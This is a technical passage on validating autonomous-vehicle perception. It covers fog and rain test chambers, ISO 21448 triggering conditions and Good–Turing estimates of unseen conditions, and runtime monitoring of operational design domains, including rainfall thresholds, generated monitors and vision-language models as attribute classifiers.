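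The chamber's size limits how well its results apply to roads. The street scene was 18 m long, and at an optical range of 23 m, about 10% of the light gets through that much fog. At the robotaxi's lowest permitted visibility, 200 m, the same loss occurs at about 157 m, where a pedestrian appears about one-ninth as tall in the image as at 18 m. If the chamber produced fog with a 200 m range, 76% of the light would get through, and the test would be too easy. The chamber can reproduce either the loss of contrast or the small size of a distant pedestrian, but not both unless the company uses smaller targets or shrinks the images.

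Rain chambers also need checking against real rain. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements at a German facility where a setting of 50 mm/h produced an average of 31.2 mm/h. At the French chamber, a setting of 17 mm/h produced 19 mm/h, and a setting of 175 mm/h produced 139 mm/h. In another experiment the paper cites, a lidar detected more points on a target at 120 mm/h than at lower settings, apparently because a change of nozzles had altered the drops.

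Xia and colleagues describe the artificial rain along the path between sensor and target. They measured the size and speed of drops at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 m. They compared these measurements with about 10,000 samples of real rain to estimate the equivalent real rainfall for each path and its uncertainty. They then checked whether a lidar's point counts and reflectivity matched those in 728 samples recorded in real rain. The two best paths were equivalent to 11.54 ± 0.31 and 8.28 ± 0.34 mm/h.

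Both values are above the robotaxi's limit of 7.6 mm/h. The company could use those paths to test how the detector behaves just outside its ODD, but it would need lighter rain to support a claim about how the detector behaves inside it. It would also need recordings from wet streets, because rain falling between a stationary sensor and a target doesn't reproduce spray from a lorry or headlights reflected in the road.

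## Estimating and finding unknown conditions inside the domain

Developers can collect, count or simulate images only for conditions that someone has named, so a vehicle can be within every limit of its ODD, with training images in every cell, and still meet something nobody described. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor roadworks. If its developers had noticed the missing rain, they could have filled that cell with images of people in dark coats and still had the problem, because clothing colour was not an attribute.

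### Triggering conditions in ordinary traffic

Some failures involve only ordinary objects. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car has to stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, which all appear in any serious driving dataset. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a NASA workshop talk, Koopman (2018) gave examples of perception systems that missed a person in front of a dark vehicle and another next to a light pole. In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, Koopman (2025) added the example of a crash into an articulated bus.

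ISO 21448, a 2022 standard, calls such circumstances *triggering conditions*. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, which concerns systems that behave dangerously although nothing in them has broken. In its model, as Abrecht and colleagues apply it to neural networks, a triggering condition activates a weakness in a component. The component then gives a wrong output, which may cause the vehicle to behave hazardously. With the yellow coat, the weakness is a lack of similar training examples, the wrong output is a missed pedestrian, and the hazardous behaviour is a failure to brake.

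*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ice sheets on a lorry's roof. A car that cannot detect the ice will not leave extra distance, and if the ice falls, an abrupt swerve may endanger someone in the next lane. The robotaxi company's ODD excludes snowfall and icy roads, but its cars could still meet a lorry carrying ice down from the hills on a clear morning, when conditions are within both limits.

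### The four areas of ISO 21448

The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous for the system in question.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a pedestrian crosses in daylight and the taxi stops | Area 2: engineers have found that low sun hides pedestrians at one junction |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: someone crosses in a costume nobody has recorded, and the detector finds them | Area 3: someone crosses in a yellow coat, and nobody has found out that the detector misses yellow coats |

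Developers try to shrink Areas 2 and 3. Discovering the problem with yellow coats moves it from Area 3 to Area 2, but the danger to pedestrians stays the same until engineers fix the detector or restrict the vehicle. Retraining can also move scenarios into Area 3 if the new model fails where the old one worked and nobody repeats the test.

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes the order of work under the SOTIF standard. Developers specify the system and its ODD, look for weaknesses and triggering conditions, test the known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and evaluate the remaining risk. After release, they must monitor the system in the field. The standard gives no figure for how much unknown risk is acceptable. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), it suggests 16 methods for evaluating that risk, and the criterion is whether the likelihood of meeting an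 unknown hazardous scenario is "sufficiently small".

### The heavy-tail argument

Suppose a single triggering condition occurs in one of every 1,000 drive segments in one city. In another city, a hundred different conditions each occur in one of every 100,000. The total rate is the same, but fixing one condition removes all the risk in the first city and only 1% of it in the second. Finding the conditions also takes longer in the second city. In 3,000 segments, engineers have a 95% chance of encountering the first city's condition, but they would encounter only about three of the second city's hundred.

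Koopman made this argument with larger numbers. A company drives a billion test miles and meets an unsafe surprise every million miles on average.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | Nearly all, about ten times each | About 1%, nearly all of them once |
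| Average distance between surprises after fixing every kind seen | Very long | 1.01 million miles |

In the second case, the company fixes about 1,000 separate problems and the vehicle is hardly safer. A distribution like this has a *heavy tail*, meaning that its rare events are so numerous that together they matter as much as the common ones. Koopman warned in a 2018 blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, that a process of driving, failing and fixing might not work when the tail is heavy. The forum essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* goes further and concludes that iterative improvement cannot handle long tails at all.

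That conclusion assumes each fix deals with one kind of surprise. If every fix in the second case also dealt with 50 kinds that nobody had seen, fixing 1,000 problems could remove up to half the risk. The robotaxi company's rule of stopping for any object at least 20 cm high is meant to work this way, since it applies to objects nobody listed. It would not help with the worker's stop sign, which requires the car to understand the scene. Fixes can also do less than expected. Koopman cites a March 2026 report that a school district tried to help train Waymo's vehicles to stop for school buses, but the effort failed. He suspects that systems trained end to end, from sensor data to driving, make unwanted behavior hard to correct, though he calls this speculation.

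### Estimating what has not yet appeared

Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on the same kind of problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. Given a sample of items of various kinds, they wanted the probability that the next item would be of a kind not yet seen. Statisticians call this the *missing mass*. The Good–Turing estimate is

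missing mass ≈ *f*₁ / *n*,

where *n* is the number of items and *f*₁ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once. If the robotaxi company finds 40 kinds of triggering condition that each appeared once in 10,000 drive segments, the chance that the next segment shows a new kind is about 0.4%, or one in 250. Segments without a triggering condition all count as one very common kind.

The number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of segments *n*, estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of the kinds not yet seen. A kind with probability *p* appears exactly once in *n* segments with probability *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected value of the estimate is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ over all kinds. The same kind adds *p* to the missing mass if it appears in none of the *n* segments, so the expected missing mass is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. The two sums are almost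 equal for large *n*, so the estimate works without knowing how many kinds exist or how common they are.

A company could also use the estimate to tell which of Koopman's two cases it is in. If there were 100 kinds of surprise, almost none would appear exactly once in a billion miles, whereas if there were 100,000, about 990 would. That gives an estimate of one new surprise per 1.01 million miles, matching the table.

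A related estimator, Chao's lower bound, gives the minimum number of unseen kinds as *f*₁² / (2*f*₂), where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers of kinds seen exactly once and exactly twice. If 15 kinds appeared twice in the company's data, at least 53 more are missing. On average, each would occur in at most one segment in 13,000, so finding and fixing them one at a time would be slow.

The random error is modest in this example. A common approximation for the standard error, √(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂) / *n*, gives about 0.08 percentage points. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the mean squared error can reach about 0.61/*n*, which for 10,000 segments means a typical error of 0.8 percentage points, twice the estimate. But that worst case requires far more than 40 kinds seen only once in 10,000 segments.

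### Where the estimate fails

The formula assumes that the segments are independent and come from the same distribution as future driving, but segments from one drive are not independent. Suppose the 10,000 segments came from 500 drives, and 30 further kinds, such as a street festival, each appeared in several segments of a single drive. Counting by segment excludes these 30 from the kinds seen only once, and the estimate is 0.08 new kinds per drive of 20 segments. If we count by drive instead, they are included, which brings the number of kinds seen only once to 70 and the estimate to 70/500, or 0.14 per drive.

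Conditions also change over time. An estimate based on driving from April to September applies to the next summer segment but not to the first icy morning, and a count made before electric scooters arrived would not have helped developers anticipate them.

Reviewers also have to recognise a new kind of condition when it occurs. When a detector misses a pedestrian and the taxi passes without touching them, the log may contain nothing unusual. If reviewers overlook half of the kinds that occurred only once, the estimate falls from 0.4% to 0.2% even though conditions on the street haven't changed. Reviewers must also decide whether a yellow raincoat and a yellow work vest are one kind or two, and finer distinctions usually raise the estimate.

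The formula also ignores severity, so 40 new kinds of advertising hoarding count the same as 40 new ways to miss a child. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) proposes multiplying the probability of each rarely seen state by a weight for its consequences. This works for states that have appeared a few times, but nobody can set the weight for a state that nobody has seen.

### Applications to driving and other data

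Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, asked when a developer can stop looking for new types of traffic scenario. They treated this as a coupon collector's problem, which concerns how many random draws it takes to get every item in a set. Their procedure adds an imaginary undiscovered type with a chosen probability to the known types, then repeatedly simulates random draws until every type has appeared. If the developer has collected more scenarios than 95% of the simulations needed, and has found no new type, the list counts as complete for types at least as common as the imaginary one.

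With an imaginary scenario type of probability 0.001, three of the four test distributions required about 3,000 scenarios. A short calculation gives nearly the same answer, since such a type has a 5% chance of not appearing in 2,995 scenarios. The fourth distribution, meant to resemble city traffic, required 46,007 because it included known types with probabilities of 0.0001, and the simulation ran until those appeared again. Much of that number is therefore unrelated to undiscovered types, since the developer already has examples of the known ones.

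The rule also limits the probability of each unlisted type separately, not their total. A list could include every type with a probability of one in 10,000 or more and still miss 10,000 types that each have a probability of one in a million and together make up 1% of driving. Good–Turing estimates the total probability of the unlisted types, which is the more useful number if the tail is heavy.

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues from Ingolstadt and Audi applied the rule to HighD, a set of German motorway recordings, in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025). They used a neural network to sort three-second scenes into categories instead of relying on a list written by experts.

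| Categories in use | Scenes needed to find a type of probability 0.001 | Scenes needed for probability 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 |

Roßberg and colleagues trained on 9,841 scenes. By the middle column, that is enough for 64 categories but far too few for 128. They acknowledge that they have no reliable way to choose the right number of categories. They also balanced the data to make staying in lane, changing left and changing right about equally common, so the frequencies behind these figures are not those of a real motorway.

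Pal and colleagues generalise Good–Turing to estimate "blind-spot mass", the total probability of all states that appear fewer than *τ* times in the data. When *τ* = 1, this is the missing mass. They tested it on motion data from wearable sensors and on 275 hospital admissions, not on driving. In both, about 95% of the probability belonged to states with fewer than five examples.

Pal and colleagues calculated the 95% by using each state's share of the data as its probability, not by Good–Turing estimation. Their method gives every unseen state a probability of zero, so the figure measures how thinly the data cover the states that did appear. It also depends on the definition of a state. In one of the wearable datasets, adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement to the definition increased the number of observed states from 14 to 78 and raised the blind-spot mass. The match between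 two unrelated datasets is therefore weak evidence for the general law that Pal and colleagues infer from it.

### Expert analysis

The easiest way to search for unknown conditions is to consult a published list, which requires no driving. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik listed everything that had mattered in their projects, including street dining, funeral processions, low-flying aircraft, bouncing drink cans and smashed insects on a sensor. After four pages, they called the list "almost certainly incomplete". A robotaxi company could check its ODD against the list in an afternoon and would probably find conditions it had omitted.

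More systematic methods start from the system. ISO 21448 includes cause trees, which work backwards from a hazard to its possible causes. The standard recommends system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) when engineers do not understand well enough how the system and its surroundings interact (*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023)). In STPA, analysts draw the loops of commands and feedback that control the vehicle, then ask how each command could be missing, wrong or late. For a braking command, they would ask what could make the camera wrongly report a clear road, and might think of a person standing against a dark van.

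Analysts using these methods stop when they reach the end of the tree or diagram, but they cannot tell from this what they overlooked. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) applies expert analysis to collision avoidance on a mobile robot and leaves a quantitative argument about the remaining risk to future work.

The company could roughly estimate how many conditions it has missed by having two teams list them separately. If one team lists 50 conditions, the other lists 40, and 20 are on both lists, the second team found 40% of the first team's conditions. If it also found 40% of all conditions, there are about 100 in total, and about 30 are on neither list. But engineers with similar training tend to think of the same conditions, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

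*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) combines expert knowledge with data. Experts draw a network of the conditions they believe affect perception, and a program learns the probabilities from recorded scenes. The method then counts the scenes that are improbable under the network. At a 5% significance level, about 50 scenes in 1,000 should look improbable by chance. If 90 do, the method attributes the excess to a missing condition and adds one to the network. Someone still has to examine the 90 scenes to identify that condition. The search can stop when the excess disappears, but this means only that the network explains the variables it contains.

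### Searching for confident errors

A detector's low-confidence outputs are easy to find by their scores, so unknown unknowns are more likely to be among its confident errors, such as a high-confidence "no pedestrian" where a pedestrian is standing. Engineers can find these errors in labelled images, sort them by confidence, and look for what the most confident ones have in common. If the images aren't labelled, engineers can compare the camera with another sensor and have people review the images where the lidar measured an upright object but the camera detector found nothing.

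Engineers can also alter an image slightly and check whether the perception system's output changes. If a mild blur makes the system miss a pedestrian, it was probably close to missing that pedestrian in the original image. Koopman reported experiments like this, where blur, defocus and haze all caused significant problems. Once engineers have found a few misses, they can look for a pattern in the surroundings, such as a light pole next to the person.

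When a targeted search turns up no more errors, the company may just be looking in the wrong place, so it also needs a random sample to decide on statistical grounds when to stop. If people check 300 random, independent cases in which the detector was confident and find no errors, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate among such cases is below 1%, although the sample could easily contain no yellow coats.

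### Mining fleet data for anomalies

Vehicles meet conditions that no expert would think of. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019) says that discovering unknown unknowns requires extensive field data, and proposes using the frequency of novel inputs to measure how well developers know the domain. In practice, software flags recordings with hard braking, conflicting sensor readings or unfamiliar images, and people sort them by type.

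Good–Turing can guide this work as well as measure its progress. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) describes an algorithm that chooses among several sources of items by estimating the chance that each source's next item will be new and interesting. Suppose the robotaxi company has mined 2,000 segments from each of three districts and found 4, 12 and 30 kinds of condition that appeared only once. The estimates are 0.2%, 0.6% and 1.5%, so the company should send its next test cars to the third district. Because the algorithm counts only interesting items, the company could count only dangerous conditions, if reviewers can recognise them.

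The company could stop when the estimate falls below a limit in every district. But people see only the recordings that the software flags, so a condition that causes neither hard braking nor disagreement between sensors is never counted.

### Searching in simulation

A simulator can try millions of combinations of conditions without endangering anyone, but random sampling is inefficient when failures are rare. If the system fails once in a million runs, collecting 100 failures takes about 100 million runs. *Importance sampling* makes difficult situations more common in the simulation, then reweights the results to correct for the change. If one run in 100 now fails and the weights are roughly equal, about 10,000 runs give a similarly precise estimate of the failure rate. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied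 an adaptive version to a complete driving system, including its learned perception.

This method has a clear stopping point, when the confidence interval around the failure probability is narrow enough. However, that probability applies to a simulated world whose contents somebody had to choose. Koopman objects that simulation "only tests things you have thought of", and a simulator without yellow coats cannot produce a failure caused by one. Simulation can still find combinations that nobody thought of. In the work on landing by camera, the engineers chose to vary the sun's position, and the simulation identified glare from a low sun close to normal daylight, although nobody had specified that this part of the range was dangerous.

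| Search | When to stop | What can remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Expert analysis | The analysts have worked through the whole list or diagram | Anything outside their experience |
| Expert network with a statistical check | No more unexplained scenes than chance would produce | Effects of unrecorded variables |
| Confident errors | A random sample of confident outputs contains few enough errors | Rare conditions absent from the sample |
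| Fleet anomalies | The Good–Turing estimate falls below a limit | Failures that trigger no flag |
| Simulation | The failure probability is precise enough | Anything the simulator lacks |

### Bounding the remainder or monitoring it

The case for a bound is that testers can count failures without knowing their causes. In Koopman's second example, the company could not fix its heavy tail of 100,000 kinds of surprise, but it correctly measured their total rate over a billion miles of driving.

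According to a formula in an annex to ISO 21448, a vehicle must drive −ln(1 − *α*)/*R* hours without hazardous behaviour to show with confidence *α* that such behaviour occurs at most *R* times per hour. For a rate of one per 100 million hours and 95% confidence, that is about 300 million hours. Kalra and Paddock reached a similar conclusion about deaths and injuries in *Driving to Safety*. Test fleets would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, which could take tens or hundreds of years.

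The annex's method requires less testing because it measures how often a hazardous behaviour occurs, which is more often than the harm it causes. Suppose one in ten instances of the behaviour happens where it could hurt someone, people fail to avert one in ten of those, and one in ten of the cases they fail to avert causes a serious injury. A limit of one serious injury per 100 million hours then allows one instance of the behaviour per 100,000 hours, and testing takes 300,000 hours.

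Putze and colleagues object that several behaviours can cause the same injury. They add that the three fractions depend on the system, so developers cannot simply take them from existing field data. For example, a vehicle that prefers motorways will follow more lorries. Their corrected formula adds up the risk from every combination of triggering condition, behaviour and hazardous event. But it assumes that harm arises only from combinations somebody has identified, so it puts no upper limit on the risk from unknown ones.

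The missing mass could supply the absent term, because even if the system fails in every new condition, its failure rate is at most the rate in known conditions plus the missing mass. To bound the missing mass, the company could freeze its list of conditions and drive fresh segments. If 3,000 independent segments contain nothing new, the missing mass is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Getting it below one in a million takes three million such segments, or 50,000 hours if each lasts a minute. That is feasible for a large fleet, but a single new kind of billboard would raise the bound above one in a million unless reviewers can reliably exclude harmless novelties.

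Others doubt that any calculation before release can settle the question of unknown conditions. In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2023) of Bosch compare the developer to an astronomer who models two planets and has never seen the third. More observations of the two planets make the model's numbers more precise, but the model is still wrong. Gansch and Adee conclude that developers can never completely disregard uncertainty about what their models omit in an open environment, and that observation in the field is better suited to reducing it than redundancy in the vehicle. They do not reject estimates altogether, since they also want developers to argue before release that this uncertainty is low enough. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that if unknown hazards have a heavy-tailed distribution, finding enough of them for high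 confidence may cost more than any developer can pay, even when all the evidence about known hazards is good. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, criticise safety standards for concentrating on identified hazards.

Monitoring alone is a poor basis for a first release because it discovers dangerous conditions by exposing people to them. A bound on how often these conditions occur can help a developer decide how much exposure to accept, if they apply it only to the places, seasons and software version the data came from. Developers can realistically establish such bounds for fairly frequent events, such as a new condition every few thousand segments. Bounding the rate of deaths would take more driving than they can do before release, so they have to rely on other arguments and on watching a small fleet closely.

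With a missing mass of 0.4%, ten robotaxis that each drive 600 one-minute segments a day would initially meet conditions absent from the company's data about 24 times a day, and a hundred robotaxis about 240 times. If one in 1,000 of these encounters is dangerous, ten robotaxis would have a dangerous encounter about every six weeks, and a hundred would have one about every four days. The company can estimate the missing mass before launch, but it can learn what fraction of the encounters are dangerous only by examining what its vehicles do in them.

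## Checking in operation that conditions are still inside the domain

ISO's standard for writing an ODD explicitly excludes monitoring requirements, but it explains that monitoring is meant to predict an exit from the ODD early enough for the vehicle to continue in a more limited mode, ask a person to take over, or move to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable and usually stopped state. During trials, a safety operator or dispatcher may do the monitoring instead. Aviation certification guidance is stricter and, according to Torens and Gupta (2025) of the German Aerospace Center, requires environmental conditions to be supervised during operation.

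The simplest monitor is a rule that compares a measured value with a declared limit. How well it works depends on the measurement, and some ODD attributes are much easier to measure than others.

### How a vehicle can check each attribute

| Source | Attributes it can check | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Map and position | Zone, road type, speed limit | The map is out of date, or the position is a few metres off |
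| Clock and calendar | Time of day, height and direction of the sun | They contain nothing about cloud or shade |
| Vehicle sensors | Light, own speed, rain on the windscreen, road grip | They measure only where the vehicle already is |
| Outside services | Rainfall, visibility, forecasts, road closures | The data arrive late or describe somewhere else |
| Perception | Roadworks, faded markings, unusual road users | The check relies on the function whose limits are in question |

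Position and time are the easiest conditions to check, but they are often proxies for other conditions. Torens and Gupta give the example of an ODD that limits operation to between 10 am and 2 pm. At 2 pm solar time in Braunschweig, the sun is about 53° above the horizon in late June and 10° in late December. If the limit is meant to keep low sun out of the camera's view, the monitor should calculate the sun's angle instead of checking the time.

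A car can estimate road grip from how its wheels slip when it brakes or accelerates, but by then it is already on the slippery surface. A forecast or a road-surface sensor gives earlier warning, but with less certainty about the stretch ahead.

No sensor directly measures some attributes. Torens, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, give cloudiness and "urban environment" as examples. They suggest defining such concepts in terms of measurements, so that light rain, for example, is rain below a certain drop size and rate. This works only if there are measurements that separate the cases. An engineer can write "cobblestone" into an ODD, but a vehicle may have no sensor that distinguishes cobblestones from concrete.

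Checking an ODD attribute through perception is circular. Suppose the ODD excludes roadworks and the perception function misses 20% of them. A monitor that relies on the function's output will report "no roadworks" at the missed sites, just as it would on a clear street. The vehicle probably also misreads the cones and temporary lanes at those sites, so the monitor fails where it is most needed.

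A second source of information helps if it fails for different reasons than the detector. If the detector misses 20% of roadworks, the road authority publishes 70%, and their omissions are unrelated, the share that both miss is 6%. In practice the share would be higher, because a small repair that started an hour ago is likely to be both missing from the authority's list and hard to recognise. The developer can also use perception for the easier task of checking the road against the map. If lidar finds the kerb a metre from its mapped position, the system has detected a change without having to identify any cones.

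### A rule for rainfall

The robotaxi company's rainfall limit is a one-minute mean of 7.6 mm/h, measured by a roadside gauge that resolves 0.01 mm. To turn this limit into a monitor, the company must also decide when a taxi should start to leave, when it may resume, and what it should do if there is no reading. The numbers here are invented to show how these decisions depend on each other.

Each step of the gauge adds 0.6 mm/h to a one-minute reading, so a reading can be 7.2 or 7.8 mm/h but nothing in between. A taxi that waited for 7.8 would already be outside its ODD, with the parking manoeuvre still to come. The company therefore adds up the delays:

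1. When rain gets steadily heavier, a one-minute mean lags behind the current rate by 30 seconds.
2. The reading takes up to 10 seconds to reach the taxi.
3. The taxi needs up to 90 seconds to drive to a safe place and park.

The total is 130 seconds. If rain in this city rarely increases by more than 1.2 mm/h per minute, it can increase by 2.6 mm/h in that time. The taxi must therefore start leaving at 5.0 mm/h, which the company rounds down to the gauge's next step, 4.8. A car with a driver who could take over within 10 seconds would need only 50 seconds in total, and could continue until the reading reached 6.6 mm/h.

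| Part of the rule | Setting |
|---|---|
| Declared limit | 7.6 mm/h |
| Start to leave | Reading of 4.8 mm/h or more |
| Resume service | Readings of 3.0 mm/h or less for ten minutes |
| No reading for 10 seconds | Treat as outside, unless the last readings were near zero |

The level for resuming has to be lower than the level for leaving. If both were 4.8 mm/h, a shower that wavered between 4.2 and 4.8 would make the taxi park and set off again every few minutes.

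The last row covers broken equipment. Torens and colleagues note that if a sensor fails, nobody can tell whether the system is inside its ODD, so the system cannot safely use the machine-learning component. In dry weather, the taxi can tolerate a gap of about four minutes in the gauge readings, because rain that intensifies by 1.2 mm/h each minute takes that long to reach 4.8 mm/h. A blocked gauge is more dangerous than one that stops transmitting, because it keeps reporting zero. The company could detect the blockage by comparing the gauge with its neighbours.

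#### Late and noisy readings

A late reading produces a *missed exit*. Suppose the rain rate in a shower rises by 3 mm/h per minute instead of 1.2. By the time the reading reaches 4.8 mm/h, the actual rate is 6.3, and 26 seconds later the actual rate passes the limit. The taxi finishes parking 100 seconds after the reading, so it spends 74 seconds, or about 600 m at 30 km/h, outside its ODD. If the company had used a ten-minute mean, the lag alone would have been five minutes. If the ODD included the two-minute allowance for heavy rain that ISO permits, those 74 seconds would fall inside it.

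The distance between the gauge and the taxi also causes delays. If the edge of a shower moves at 10 m/s and reaches the taxi first, a gauge 1 km downwind registers it 100 seconds later. Changing the gauge's threshold can't remove this delay, so the company would need more gauges, or a rain sensor on the taxi as an early warning.

A noisy reading can cause a *false exit*. Suppose that in steady rain of 4 mm/h, one reading in 20 is 4.8 mm/h or higher by mistake. With one independent reading a minute, the chance of a false exit within half an hour is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Requiring two high readings in a row reduces it to about 7%. But the second reading takes another minute, in which the rain can increase by 1.2 mm/h. To allow for that, the company would have to lower the leaving level from 4.8 to 3.6 mm/h, and steady rain of 4 mm/h would then end every trip.

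The company can avoid this trade-off by buying a less noisy gauge or shortening one of the delays. If it found enough stopping places to cut the parking time from 90 seconds to 30, it could wait for the second reading and keep the leaving level at 4.8.

*Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* presents a framework for training monitors to predict, from a sequence of observations, whether a system is about to leave its ODD. It defines the ODD as the conditions in which using the machine-learning component does not endanger the system. This definition is closer to the model scope than to a list of declared limits.

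### Generating monitors from an ODD file

An ODD with dozens of attributes needs dozens of such rules, and copying them by hand can introduce mistakes. The German Aerospace Center's 2024 software generates them from limits that an engineer enters in a graphical tool. The tool exports the limits as a YAML file, and a script converts each one into a "trigger" in RTLola, a formal language for checking streams of data. RTLola can check data from recorded flights or run on board the aircraft.

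In one example, a drone standing in for an air taxi uses a camera to look for people on its landing pad. The detector's ODD covers heights from 20 to 50 m above the ground. The file also sets warning levels at 25 and 45 m, which give early notice, as the taxi's 4.8 mm/h level does.

Connecting the triggers to real data still took manual work. The flight log recorded altitude in millimetres above sea level, while the ODD used metres above the ground. In the generated example, the limits became 200 and 230 m, which is correct where the ground is 180 m above sea level. If the drone flew over a hill 20 m higher, a logged altitude of 215 m would put it only 15 m above the ground, which is outside the ODD, but the monitor would give no warning.

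In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) avoided this error in flight tests by subtracting the ground height given by a terrain map from the drone's altitude. The tests also show how an aircraft can leave a detector's ODD without having to land.

| Attribute | Permitted for the aircraft | Permitted for the person detector |
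|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to 45° | −10° to 10° |

The team chose the detector's limits from the available training data and engineering judgment. From 80 m, people appear too small for the detector, but the drone can fly there safely as long as it doesn't use "nobody detected" as evidence that the pad is empty. A software switch therefore marked detections as trustworthy only if the ODD monitor showed every value within its limits and a second, statistical monitor rated the image similar enough to the training images.

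The researchers made twelve flights and recorded 6,993 images, with mannequins in place of people. Some flights broke the limits on purpose, at 80 m or 10 m, at 15 m/s, or with the camera tilted by 45°.

The monitor also checked the drone's position against *geofences*, virtual boundaries around parts of the airfield. Torens and colleagues used them partly to control what the camera would see, because the airfield has a uniform background, while trees, streets and cars lie beyond it. This avoids the circularity, because a position check can replace the judgement that the background is plain, which only perception can make, as long as the place stays the same.

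The ODD monitor did not measure the weather because the team flew only in good daylight conditions. The detector and the monitors also ran on the same onboard computer, so one hardware fault could have disabled them all. The researchers acknowledge that certification would require independent hardware, which they left out of the study.

### Vision-language models as classifiers of ODD attributes

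A developer could train a separate detector for each attribute that can be judged only through perception, but this would take a great deal of labelling. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether general vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could judge these attributes without special training. Some of the researchers work for Volkswagen or its affiliate MOIA, and the paper includes a disclaimer that its conclusions are not necessarily Volkswagen's.

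The test set has ten images for each of 232 concepts. The concepts are based on ISO's taxonomy, with additions. A model succeeded on an image if its answer included the main concept. The table gives each model's *recall*, the share of images on which it succeeded.

| Category | Concepts | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick | Molmo-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road markings | 55 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
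| Scenery | 96 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Signs | 27 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Adverse conditions, such as illegible signs | 42 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Weather | 12 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| All | 232 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

The wording of the request mattered more than the choice between the two best models. With a plain list of all the concepts, GPT-4o's recall was 0.40. Splitting the list among five "experts", each with step-by-step instructions, raised it to 0.73. That took five requests per image and more than 24,000 tokens of instructions, which is a lot for a vehicle that needs an answer within seconds. When the model had to identify the type of street first and then look only for concepts that fit that type, a wrong first answer could exclude the right concept, and recall fell to 0.22.

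Ünal and colleagues suggest that developers who care most about bad weather may prefer GPT-4o to Gemini. The evidence is weak, because the two models' scores differ by about four images out of 120 (12 weather concepts with ten images each). Llama 4 Maverick did better than either.

The test also did not penalize naming things that were not there. A second test, on street images from the Mapillary Vistas dataset, measured these false reports for a smaller set of common elements, such as roads and standard signs. GPT-4o found 92% of the elements, and 18% of its reports were wrong. Gemini found 98%, and 29% of its reports were wrong. In a monitor, each wrong report could trigger an unnecessary stop, which Ünal and colleagues describe as a hazard in dense traffic.

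The researchers conclude that a recall of 0.73 is too low for a model to serve as the only ODD sensor on a vehicle, but that it could help people audit routes beforehand. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. Even a higher score on these images would leave much of the robotaxi's problem unsolved. Most of the images show clear examples in daylight, and the researchers excluded moving road users, such as cyclists and people on crutches. A vision-language model can also correct only some of the detector's mistakes, because both use the same camera and dirt or glare on the lens affects both.

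### Detecting degraded cameras

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), shows how such checks can go wrong on the road. It relies on cameras alone and requires the driver to supervise. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when the cameras' view has degraded and warn the driver.

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation of this software in October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records revealed more such crashes, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The monitor gave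 the driver no useful warning when the perception function had failed.

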